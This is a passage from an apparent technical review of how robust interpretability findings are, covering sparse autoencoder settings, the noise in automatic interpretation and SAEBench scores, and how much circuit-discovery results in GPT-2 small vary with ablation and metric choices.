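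Zhang and colleagues tested how well combinations of latents represent a concept, which they defined as a set of examples. For each concept, they looked at which inputs activate all the latents that its examples share. In synthetic data with overlapping groups of points, 59% of concepts in ReLU dictionaries and 76% in TopK dictionaries were indistinguishable from another concept at an L0 near 2. At an L0 near 64, about three quarters of concepts had a combination of latents that didn't cover any other whole concept, though the individual latents could still be broad. On images and restaurant reviews, picking out a concept also tended to take more latents at a higher L0. A low L0 may therefore give one latent for a blend of concepts, while a high L0 may give several broad latents that identify a concept only in combination.

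### Which conclusions should survive a change of settings?

"There are 40 latents for legal text" describes one dictionary. In a dictionary twice as wide, some of the 40 will probably split and new ones may appear, so a different count doesn't make the first wrong. Researchers reporting a count only need to state the dictionary's width, L0 and architecture.

The claim that legal text can be read from a given layer is about the model, so it should not depend on the dictionary. If one dictionary supports the claim and another doesn't, the second may lack a good latent for legal text. A researcher can check by training a linear probe directly on the activations. In *A is for Absorption*, such a probe identified first letters better than the best latent of any dictionary tested. In *SynthSAEBench*, probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best dictionary. In both cases,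 the activations contained information that the latents represented imperfectly. A probe's result can't depend on a dictionary's width, but probes involve other choices, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Claims about the effect of removing a latent are harder to classify, because they can be about the model or about the latent itself. Suppose the word "plaintiff" has its own latent, which has absorbed the legal direction. Removing the general legal latent then changes nothing on "plaintiff", and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't treat the word as legal. With a narrower dictionary, she might find a large effect. A claim about the model should hold for both dictionaries, so to test one she would do better to remove the legal direction itself, found for example with a probe. The general latent's effect can differ between dictionaries,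 so both results can be correct as claims about that latent.

### Is there a correct setting?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that researchers must find it to get latents that each represent one feature. If they are right, reporting results for every L0 from 20 to 200 would mix sound dictionaries with faulty ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad raised the same objection to multiverse analyses that include inferior options.

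Karvonen and colleagues found that no single L0 was best for every task. A lower L0 often made latents easier for people to interpret, while a higher one improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, below Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of about 200 for the same model. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task, because they found no width that gave a complete list of indivisible features.

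The case for a single correct L0 is strongest when a dictionary has one latent for every feature, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main synthetic tests. Real dictionaries probably have far fewer latents than the model has features. In *SynthSAEBench*, which imitates this shortage of latents, no L0 gave near-perfect recovery. An L0 of 25 seemed to suit most architectures, although 34 features were active on average, presumably because a narrow dictionary has no latents for many of the active features. If so, the best L0 depends on the dictionary's width. Even at a fixed width, one L0 may not suit every latent. In a Gemma dictionary with an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

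The evidence therefore supports ruling out some settings, especially a very low L0, but not choosing a single correct one. A researcher can exclude dictionaries that show clear signs of mixing and report the range of results from the rest. If she has to guess, a slightly high L0 is probably safer than a low one. In the synthetic test with a true L0 of 11, dictionaries that started training with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many incorrect ones.

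## How much of an interpretability score comes from the scoring procedure?

Developers often choose between widths, sparsity levels and architectures by scoring the finished dictionaries. Scoring also involves choices, such as which passages to test and which language model to use as judge. Two studies from 2026 varied the scoring while keeping the dictionary fixed. One found that scores for single latents were very unstable, while the other found that several scores for whole dictionaries barely changed.

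### One model writes a label and another tests it

In automatic interpretation, language models label latents and score the labels. The pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) first records where each latent fires in ten million tokens of text. An explainer model then writes a label from 40 short passages that highlight the tokens where the latent fires and list how strongly it fires on each. A judge model tests the label on other passages.

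The choice of passages shown to the explainer affects the label before scoring begins. Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the strongest examples often produces a concise label that misses weaker activations, while showing examples spread evenly across all strengths can produce a label too broad to be useful.

Four scores are common:

- **Simulation:** the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, so 0 is chance.
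- **Detection:** the judge decides for each whole passage whether the latent fires anywhere in it. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **Fuzzing:** the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Guessing again gives 0.5.
- **Purity:** the judge rates how clearly each passage expresses the labelled concept. The score is high if the latent fires most strongly on the passages that express it.

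Suppose the legal latent's strengths on "the law forbids it" are (0, 4, 0, 0). A judge that predicts (0, 8, 2, 0) gets a correlation of 0.97, because correlation ignores scale. A judge that predicts (0, 2, 8, 0) gets −0.09, because it puts the highest strength on the wrong word. Both would correctly answer yes in a detection test, which asks only whether the latent activates on the sentence. Fuzzing can miss the opposite error, since a label that names the right words but not their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. *FADE* (2025) introduced purity as one of four complementary measures and warns that relying on a single measure often gives incomplete or misleading labels.

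### Changing the procedure for the same latents

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, computed all four scores for dictionaries on two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 latents per experiment and changed one choice at a time:

- the corpus that supplied the passages (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code);
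- the random draw, with five different samples of ten passages from each latent's 100 strongest;
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini);
- the wording of the label (the original or one of three paraphrases).

For comparison, they also scored three architectures (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU) with everything else fixed. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout.

They then divided the variance in scores among these five sources. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 59% to the draw and less than 7% to architecture. Their appendix gives 50% and 2%, and a few other figures also differ. In both versions, the four scoring choices together account for more of the variance than architecture does. According to the appendix, the draw is the largest source for simulation and purity on both models (47% to 63%), and the corpus is the largest for detection (60% on Pythia and 46% on Apertus). Architecture's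 largest share is 15%, for detection on Apertus, where it accounts for more than the explainer or the wording.

The five shares add up to about 100% without the ordinary differences between latents. They therefore rank the sources but don't show how noisy a latent's score is. For that, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between latents. They call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus:

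| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label hardly changes its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that the judge responds to the label's meaning. Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which could make the scores look more stable than they are, but when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, the ICCs for both scores on Pythia were still about 0.8 or higher.

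Fuzzing did poorly in every row, though this may reflect the team's implementation more than fuzzing in general. Its average score was between 0.51 and 0.57, too little above guessing to rank latents consistently. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) analysed data in which other judges averaged 0.84 on fuzzing tests for a GPT-2 dictionary.

The judge saw at most ten firing passages and ten silent ones per latent, so one changed answer moved the detection score by at least 0.05, about as much as scores typically varied between latents within one draw. The small number of passages is probably part of the reason the ICC for detection was low. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) used 50 of each kind, which would reduce the effect of one changed answer to 0.01.

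### Stable averages, different top tens

Researchers often use these scores to pick a few latents for closer study. Those picks should not depend on the draw, but they did. On Pythia, the ten latents with the best simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another 0.82 times as much as two random selections would. For detection, the overlap was 2.1 times chance on Pythia and 0.99 times chance on Apertus. Even at 2.1 times chance, two lists of ten shared fewer than one latent on average. When only the wording changed, the detection lists for Pythia shared about nine of their ten latents.

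The average detection score gave no hint of this. It stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws on Pythia and rounded to 0.60 in every draw on Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that stable averages hide instability in individual latents. That is true of detection and fuzzing, but the averages for simulation and purity were not stable across draws:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia |
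|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.62 |

The simulation averages range over more than 0.6 across draws and follow almost the same pattern in two unrelated models. If chance had affected each latent separately, averaging over some 200 latents would have cancelled most of it, and the averages should differ by only a few hundredths. Something about each draw probably shifted all the scores together. Each draw may have used the same random seed for every latent and so picked passages of the same rank. The ICC used for the draws counts a shared shift as disagreement, which would help explain its negative values. But a shared shift leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't explain the poor overlap between top tens.

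The simulation results also may not carry over to other implementations. The paper defines simulation over tokens, but a judge following its printed prompt would return one number per text. If the team used this prompt, they computed each correlation from far fewer numbers than usual, which would make it noisier.

The labels did not cause the instability. For latent 2208 on Pythia, all five draws led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Comparing the labels from two runs therefore does not show whether their scores agree.

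Differences between corpora are harder to interpret. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a latent may score differently on Wikipedia and on the Pile because it is specific to a domain, in which case the difference is not noise. Latent 7223, for example, got a label about bacterial species on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub code, with fairly high simulation scores on both (0.87 and 0.79). The corpus also determines which latents researchers can score. Of the Pythia latents in the team's sample, 258 fired on at least one passage from the Pile, but only 215 did on Wikipedia.

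The researchers argue that domain can't fully explain the disagreement, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. They cite a top-ten overlap of 0.68 times chance. But their appendix gives the same figure as the Pythia average over all pairs of corpora, so it may not be specific to the Pile and C4.

Replacing the judge with a closely related model seems to affect scores much less than drawing new passages does. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train dictionaries, rescored its latents with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and the two sets of scores correlated at between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on the training method. Scores from less similar judges might correlate less.

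### Rescoring one dictionary five times

Chanin audited the scores that SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues' test suite, gives to whole dictionaries. He ran each test five times, with different seeds, on one Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents. Since the dictionary never changed, all the variation came from the scoring. From it he calculated the smallest difference between two dictionaries, each scored once, that is unlikely to be noise:

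|Δ|* = 2.78 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93 s

Here s is the standard deviation over the five runs. The √2 accounts for the noise in both dictionaries' scores, and 2.78 is the usual factor for 95% confidence when s is estimated from five runs.

| Metric | What it tests | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | Recognising a concept from one latent, over 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
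| sae-probes, k = 5 | The same with five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | Recognising a concept from one latent, over 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | The same with five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL disentangle | Editing one fact about an entity without changing others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automatic interpretation | Predicting firing from labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
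| SCR, 10 latents | Removing a bias from a classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | The same with more latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | Disrupting one classifier but not related ones | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Suppose dictionary A beats dictionary B by 0.02 in sparse probing, with one run each. With five latents, the gap exceeds the 0.012 threshold and is probably not scoring noise. With one latent, the threshold is 0.035, and a second run could easily reverse the result.

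The thresholds also depend on the dictionary. For a Gemma dictionary with 16,000 latents, the standard deviation at k = 1 was 0.004 instead of 0.009, so a gap of 0.02 would pass there. Repeated scoring helps too. By Chanin's formula, the threshold for the larger dictionary at k = 1 falls from 0.035 to about 0.020 with three runs per dictionary and to about 0.013 with five. (The paper prints smaller multipliers for repeated runs, but they don't follow from its formula.)

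Automatic interpretation looks far more reliable here than in the study of single latents, mainly because SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents. If chance moves one latent's score by 0.1, it moves an average of 1,000 by only about 0.1/√1000 ≈ 0.003, which is close to the 0.004 that Chanin measured. The average can therefore be useful for comparing two dictionaries even if individual scores are too noisy for choosing a latent. Averaging wouldn't remove a shift that affects all latents together, as seems to have happened with the simulation scores.

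### When the training seed picks the winner

A gap above the threshold shows that two particular dictionaries differ. It doesn't show that one design is better, because retraining the same design from another seed also changes the score. To measure this effect, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka dictionary, each from three seeds. The versions differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used.

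On nine of 34 metrics, each seed produced a different best version. These included sparse probing with one latent, and SCR and TPP with ten latents, the usual setting for both. Anyone who trained each version once would have reported a winner on these metrics that depended on the seed. Chanin acknowledges that the count of nine is weak evidence by itself. Completely random winners would produce about 13 such metrics on average.

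His breakdown of the variance is more informative. In sparse probing with five latents, the training seed accounted for 64% of the variance, the version for 9%, and changes between checkpoints in the same training run for the rest. The gap of 0.02 at k = 5 in the example above may therefore be real but not caused by the design. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variance on only seven metrics: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL disentangle.

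### Which comparisons remain usable

The metrics still detect large differences between architectures. Chanin also compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries at two sparsity levels, and the metrics broadly agreed on the ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Among the four similar Matryoshka versions, the average was 0.08, so the choice of metric largely determined which version ranked first.

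Large differences between architectures don't appear on every score, though. On Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues found that Matryoshka scored 0.44 standard deviations below ReLU on simulation, but the two were practically equal on fuzzing. On Apertus, BatchTopK averaged 0.70 on detection, while the other two architectures averaged 0.62. Based on their reported standard deviations, that gap is more than half a standard deviation, although they describe all the architectural effects on Apertus as small.

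Some metrics are precise enough for smaller comparisons. The best in Chanin's audit was sae-probes, probably because it uses 113 datasets instead of five. On that metric, differences between his BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries were at least five times as large as the fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next. Automatic interpretation had low rescoring noise, but the dictionaries scored so similarly on it that their differences were only 1.8 times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints.

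Researchers can make the other scores more precise by averaging over runs. For single latents, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over n draws as n · ICC / (1 + (n − 1) · ICC). Detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.18, so averaging five draws gives a reliability of 0.52, and reaching 0.75 takes about 14 draws. Averaging over more draws of the same kind would hardly help for simulation, because its ICC is close to zero.

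### A reliable score can measure the wrong thing

Two SAEBench metrics, SCR and TPP, have a more basic problem than unreliability, because they can give a dictionary a lower score after more training. SCR trains a classifier on biased data, such as texts in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the latents most associated with gender. TPP removes the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession and checks whether classifiers for other professions still work. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as Chanin trained his BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, even though reconstruction improved. At its usual setting of ten latents, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries.

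Chanin also tested the metrics on synthetic data, including a perfect dictionary built from the known features. The perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. TPP scores at the usual setting were essentially unrelated to how well a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. He recommends avoiding both metrics. Sparse probing did better, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 on features the dictionaries were large enough to represent.

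In another test, Chanin shuffled a Gemma dictionary's directions among its latents. Each latent still fired on the same text but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The automatic interpretation score stayed at 0.790, while the RAVEL disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Automatic interpretation depends only on when latents fire, so a high score is no evidence about the effect of removing a latent.

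The test passages can also reveal the correct answers. Chen examined fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for one of Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries. After reconstructing the marked tokens, Chen found that the software had put an average of 3.6 marks in the wrongly marked passages and 1.9 in the correctly marked ones. A rule that counts the marks and ignores the label and the text reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models used as judges. This rule needs to know how many marks the wrong passages have, but a version without that information still beat the judges on 500 new latents, by 0.902 to 0.844.

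The judges may not have used this shortcut. When Chen gave both kinds of passages the same distribution of marks, the counting rule dropped to chance, but the score of one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. Chen therefore claims only that a high score on the original passages is weak evidence about the labels, not that published rankings are wrong. An ICC would not have revealed the problem, because a flaw present in every run adds no variance.

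Chen ran a more direct test by shuffling the labels. Chen cut new passages in which the latent's strongest token could appear anywhere, then gave a commercial model called Jev either the correct labels or shuffled ones. Jev's average simulation score was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, so the score on these passages depended on the content of the labels.

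## What happens when all the choices in a circuit study are varied together?

Van der Ben and colleagues and Chanin each varied a few scoring choices and kept everything else fixed. Mahale studied circuits instead of sparse dictionaries and varied seven kinds of choice together. Two specifications drawn at random gave different accounts of the same behaviour 73% of the time. Much of this disagreement comes from comparing tiny circuits with huge ones, but circuits of equal size still show a good deal of disagreement.

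### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit, or set of internal connections said to carry out one task, is in GPT-2 small. Its task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that the model scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and they set out to explain how.

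To look for a circuit, researchers describe the model as a graph whose nodes are the MLPs and the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block). An edge joins two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. Mahale counts 144 heads, 12 MLPs and 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, with each head's three inputs counted separately.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output by hand and found 26 heads that are mostly responsible for the model's answer, which they produce in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others steer attention away from the repeated name. The last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

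They tested this circuit by ablation, which means overwriting activations so that they no longer carry information about the answer. If the model still favours "Mary" after a researcher has ablated everything outside the circuit, the circuit is enough for the task. Three replacement values are common:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the average activation over other texts, in this case sentences with three unrelated names.
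- Resample ablation uses the activation from one such text.

Wang and colleagues chose the mean activation rather than zero because zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on the mean as a baseline.

The usual score is faithfulness. If D is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", then

faithfulness = 100% · D_circuit / D_model

The full model's average D is 3.56, so a circuit with an average of 3.1 would score 87%, the figure Wang and colleagues obtained.

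### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but ablated whole nodes, which changes those nodes' output to every later part of the model. Ablating only the edges outside the circuit gave much higher scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of sparing the positions named in the circuit, also lowered the scores.

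Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to the original hypothesis, with edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The score also depends on whether D is averaged across prompts before or after the circuit's value is divided by the model's. Suppose D is 4 and 1 on two prompts for the model, and 3 and 2 for the circuit. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first.

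Different ablations can measure different things, so not all of this variation is measurement noise. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from known instructions, so its true algorithm is certain. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit needs the edge. Resample ablation replaces it with the positions from another text, which are the same, so the circuit can omit the edge. An earlier study tested three automatic discovery methods that used resample ablation, but it compared their results with the circuit required under zero ablation, and all three seemed to fail. All three had perfectly recovered the circuit required under resample ablation.

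Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can define the best circuit for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation and the metric. This is another form of Del Giudice and Gangestad's objection to multiverse analyses, and it also applies to Mahale's study.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

Researchers now usually use a program to find the circuit. Testing 32,491 edges one at a time on every prompt is slow, so a popular method, edge attribution patching, estimates each edge's effect. It multiplies the change in an activation between the original prompt and a corrupted one by the gradient of the model's score. The program averages these estimates over many prompts and keeps the strongest edges.

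Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much such averages depend on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. With the fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then drew 100 random samples from the same prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit using each sample. Across three tasks and three models, pairs of these circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the average was 0.67. Circuits were more stable with newly generated prompts (average overlap 0.79) and paraphrases (0.80).

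Many of these circuits were so small that changing a single edge can noticeably lower their overlap. In one comparison on a Llama model with a billion parameters, the circuits had between 3 and 33 edges. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers its overlap with the original to 6/8 = 0.75.

Changing the settings had larger effects. On a task about comparing years, two versions of one method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the Llama model, with only three edges in common (an overlap of 0.086). But the two circuits differed from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so their performance gave little reason to prefer either.

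The selection of edges is still far from random. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings together for GPT-2 small on the same task, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits. Four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, according to the paper's list of frequencies (its text gives seven). A few edges may therefore be reliable even when the whole circuit isn't.

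### Seven choices at once

Mahale returned to GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, using a library that Miller and colleagues had released. He fixed the analysis plan publicly before the main run and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. The grid combined:

- seven objectives for scoring edges
- seven ablation methods
- four kinds of corrupted text, for the five ablation methods that use one
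- two versions of the prompts
- five seeds, which select the prompts
- four metrics for judging a circuit
- three thresholds that a circuit has to reach.

The ablation methods and corrupted texts give 5·4 + 2 = 22 combinations. Running each with 7 objectives, 2 prompt versions and 5 seeds takes 1,540 discovery runs, and the 12 combinations of metric and threshold bring the total to 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the objectives crashed because of an error in the library, which Mahale did not fix because he wanted to test the library as published. That left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of them no circuit reached the threshold, so 7,561 had a result.

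Mahale also compared what an analyst would report from each circuit, because comparing edges alone would not show whether the differences matter to anyone. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including a description of the system's general logic. He used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a statement of this kind, since a language model would have added its own variation. The main version of the statement gives the part of the model that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and how widely the circuit spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed).

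All nine possible statements occurred. The most common was "early layers, distributed", at 41.1% of results, followed by "late layers, sparse" at 28.5%. The flip rate was 73.2%; the maximum possible with nine statements is about 89%. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges.

| What the compared specifications have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Seed | 73.1% |
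| Prompt version | 72.3% |
| Corrupted text | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with the statement naming only the layers | 27.1% |

Mahale also tried other boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed, which gave flip rates of 70% to 77%. A statement that named only the layers, and not the circuit's size, had a flip rate of 57%. His simplest statement, written for a person affected by a decision, has only two possible versions but still flipped for 39.5% of pairs. None of the statements met the acceptance rule he proposes.

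### How much of the disagreement is circuit size?

Size was not one of the seven choices. It resulted from them, and it ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. Mahale therefore also computed the flip rate separately for each size, and did the same for random sets of edges:

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
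| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Three in five specifications were at one of the two extremes. All the circuits with 5,000 edges or more resulted in the same statement, evidently "early layers, distributed", and they made up about 87% of the cases with that statement. "Late layers, sparse" probably comes mostly from circuits with 10 or 20 edges.

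Mahale says that these two statements contradict each other. They do as filed documents, but the underlying findings may be compatible. The ten strongest edges could lie near the output, where the name movers write their answer, while a circuit of 10,000 edges includes nearly the whole model. Circuit size also distorts the 4% overlap, because about 18% of all pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, and such a pair can share at most 0.1% of its edges.

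On the other hand, the 27% flip rate for circuits of equal size may be too reassuring, because it includes the largest circuits, for which the statement never changes. Without the two largest sizes, the rate rises to about 45%. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough to understand would be working with the smaller sizes.

The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. Over all pairs, the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones of matching sizes (73.2% against 67.7%), but with size held fixed they were more stable (27.5% against 42.3%). In the table, this advantage appears only up to 200 edges. A random set of 1,000 edges touches every head and MLP, so it always leads to the same statement, which makes its perfect stability uninformative. For the smaller circuits, the comparison is good evidence that circuit discovery finds something real about the model.

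### Discarded specifications and combined choices

The threshold rule removed 52.3% of the specifications, very unevenly across the four metrics, which each started with 3,960. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit harms performance, had 3,947 left. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, had 877, and the other two metrics had 1,467 and 1,270. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

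Mahale had seen this imbalance in a small trial, disclosed it before finalizing the plan, and didn't adjust for it afterwards. This protects the study from the charge that he discarded inconvenient results, but the remaining specifications aren't necessarily a fair sample of the choices analysts would make, since a different threshold rule could have kept a different half.

The imbalance also affects the figure of 59.4% for a shared metric. The calculation weights every pair equally, and about 77% of the pairs with the same metric use comprehensiveness, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone used sufficiency. The two metrics also measure different things. Cutting the last few edges before the output could ruin the model's answer even if those edges couldn't produce it alone, so a circuit can do well on one metric and badly on the other without any instability.

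Mahale concludes that standardising a single choice would not solve the problem, and the table of fixed choices supports him. Standardising both the ablation method and the corrupted text might help much more. The interaction between them accounted for 79% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size, and circuits of equal size disagreed far less. Fixing either one alone lowered the flip rate by only two or three percentage points, as one would expect if their combination matters most. These figures can't show how much fixing both would help.

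The 73.2% flip rate is also specific to this grid. Mahale calls it a lower bound for the field because the library lacks at least one defensible ablation method, but adding options can lower a flip rate as well as raise it.

The study's main limitation is that it covers one small model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M with 924 discovery runs, but had not run it when he released the paper on 12 August 2026. He also designed a test on a second task. He doesn't predict whether larger models would have higher or lower flip rates.

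### Can different circuits be the same mechanism?

Low overlap would matter much less if the circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism. There was already reason to expect this, because when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that normally don't copy the name began copying it. A search that keeps these backup heads and drops the name movers might therefore find a different circuit that also works.

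In very small networks, researchers can check every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks trained on simple logical functions. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More data wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they fit equally well. Unstable estimates are a different problem, which more prompts may reduce. Either problem can cause low overlap between circuits.

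Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, made the strongest case for equivalent circuits in trained language models. Their main task was pattern copying, in which the model should predict "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They filled the pattern with words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed condition. Using three prompt samples per condition and five Pythia models, they obtained 75 circuits.

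The circuits differed a good deal, even within one band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21–27% of edges appeared in the circuits from all three samples. But a circuit from one sample was about as accurate on prompts from another sample in the same band as on prompts from its own sample.

To test whether the differences between bands mattered, the team started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on their own, whereas edges that did something special for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. Edges found in at least three conditions were enough to recover nearly all of a circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. When the team swapped internal activations between prompts with rare and common words, the output followed the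 swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time in the four larger models.

To check that their method doesn't always find equivalence, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to answer in two different ways, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that the two ways used different parts of the network. The extra edges from one circuit gave no benefit on the other task, so the test can detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement again found different circuits that transferred well.

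Bayat Makou and colleagues think the search often has to select among edges, any one of which the model can do without, so small differences in the prompts determine which ones it keeps. They do not claim that all variation between circuits is harmless.

### Mahale's reply

Mahale tested whether his circuits were interchangeable by checking whether they succeeded and failed on the same prompts. Any two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts on average. Some of this agreement arises by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

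κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's value was 0.015, and it was between 0.016 and 0.047 when he compared only circuits of the same size. He concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

Kappa is weak evidence for this. If two circuits each answer 95% of prompts correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts, yet kappa is 0. GPT-2 small almost never makes a mistake on this task, so most of the errors come from cutting away the rest of the model. Two incomplete copies of one mechanism could easily fail on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a kappa near zero for pairs of circuits from the same band, which they consider interchangeable.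 Kappa was higher, at 0.15 to 0.27, for pairs from different bands.

The choice of prompts could also have affected kappa. The seed selects the prompts, and Mahale doesn't specify whether circuits from different seeds answered the same ones. If they didn't, comparing answers by position would pair answers to different prompts and push kappa towards zero, regardless of how the circuits behave.

The raw agreement is more informative. It was 78–93% for Bayat Makou and colleagues' four larger models, well above Mahale's 60%. But many of Mahale's circuits barely perform the task. The smallest were right about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing if the test is to choose between two names. Disagreement between circuits that don't work is weak evidence about how the model performs the task. Running the transfer and swapping tests on his larger circuits, which are up to 95% accurate, would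 better settle the question.

Even if all the circuits turned out to be equivalent, an analyst who filed the statement that the behaviour depends mainly on late layers would be describing one of several interchangeable circuits as if it were the only one. Equivalence supports a claim such as "the model copies the name that occurs once", but not a claim about where the copying happens. In his preregistered comparison, Mahale found that statements differed more often than behaviour, by 33 percentage points. With size held fixed, however, the gap fell below his threshold of 10 points at six of the ten sizes, including five where it was negative.

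### What this means for sparse dictionaries

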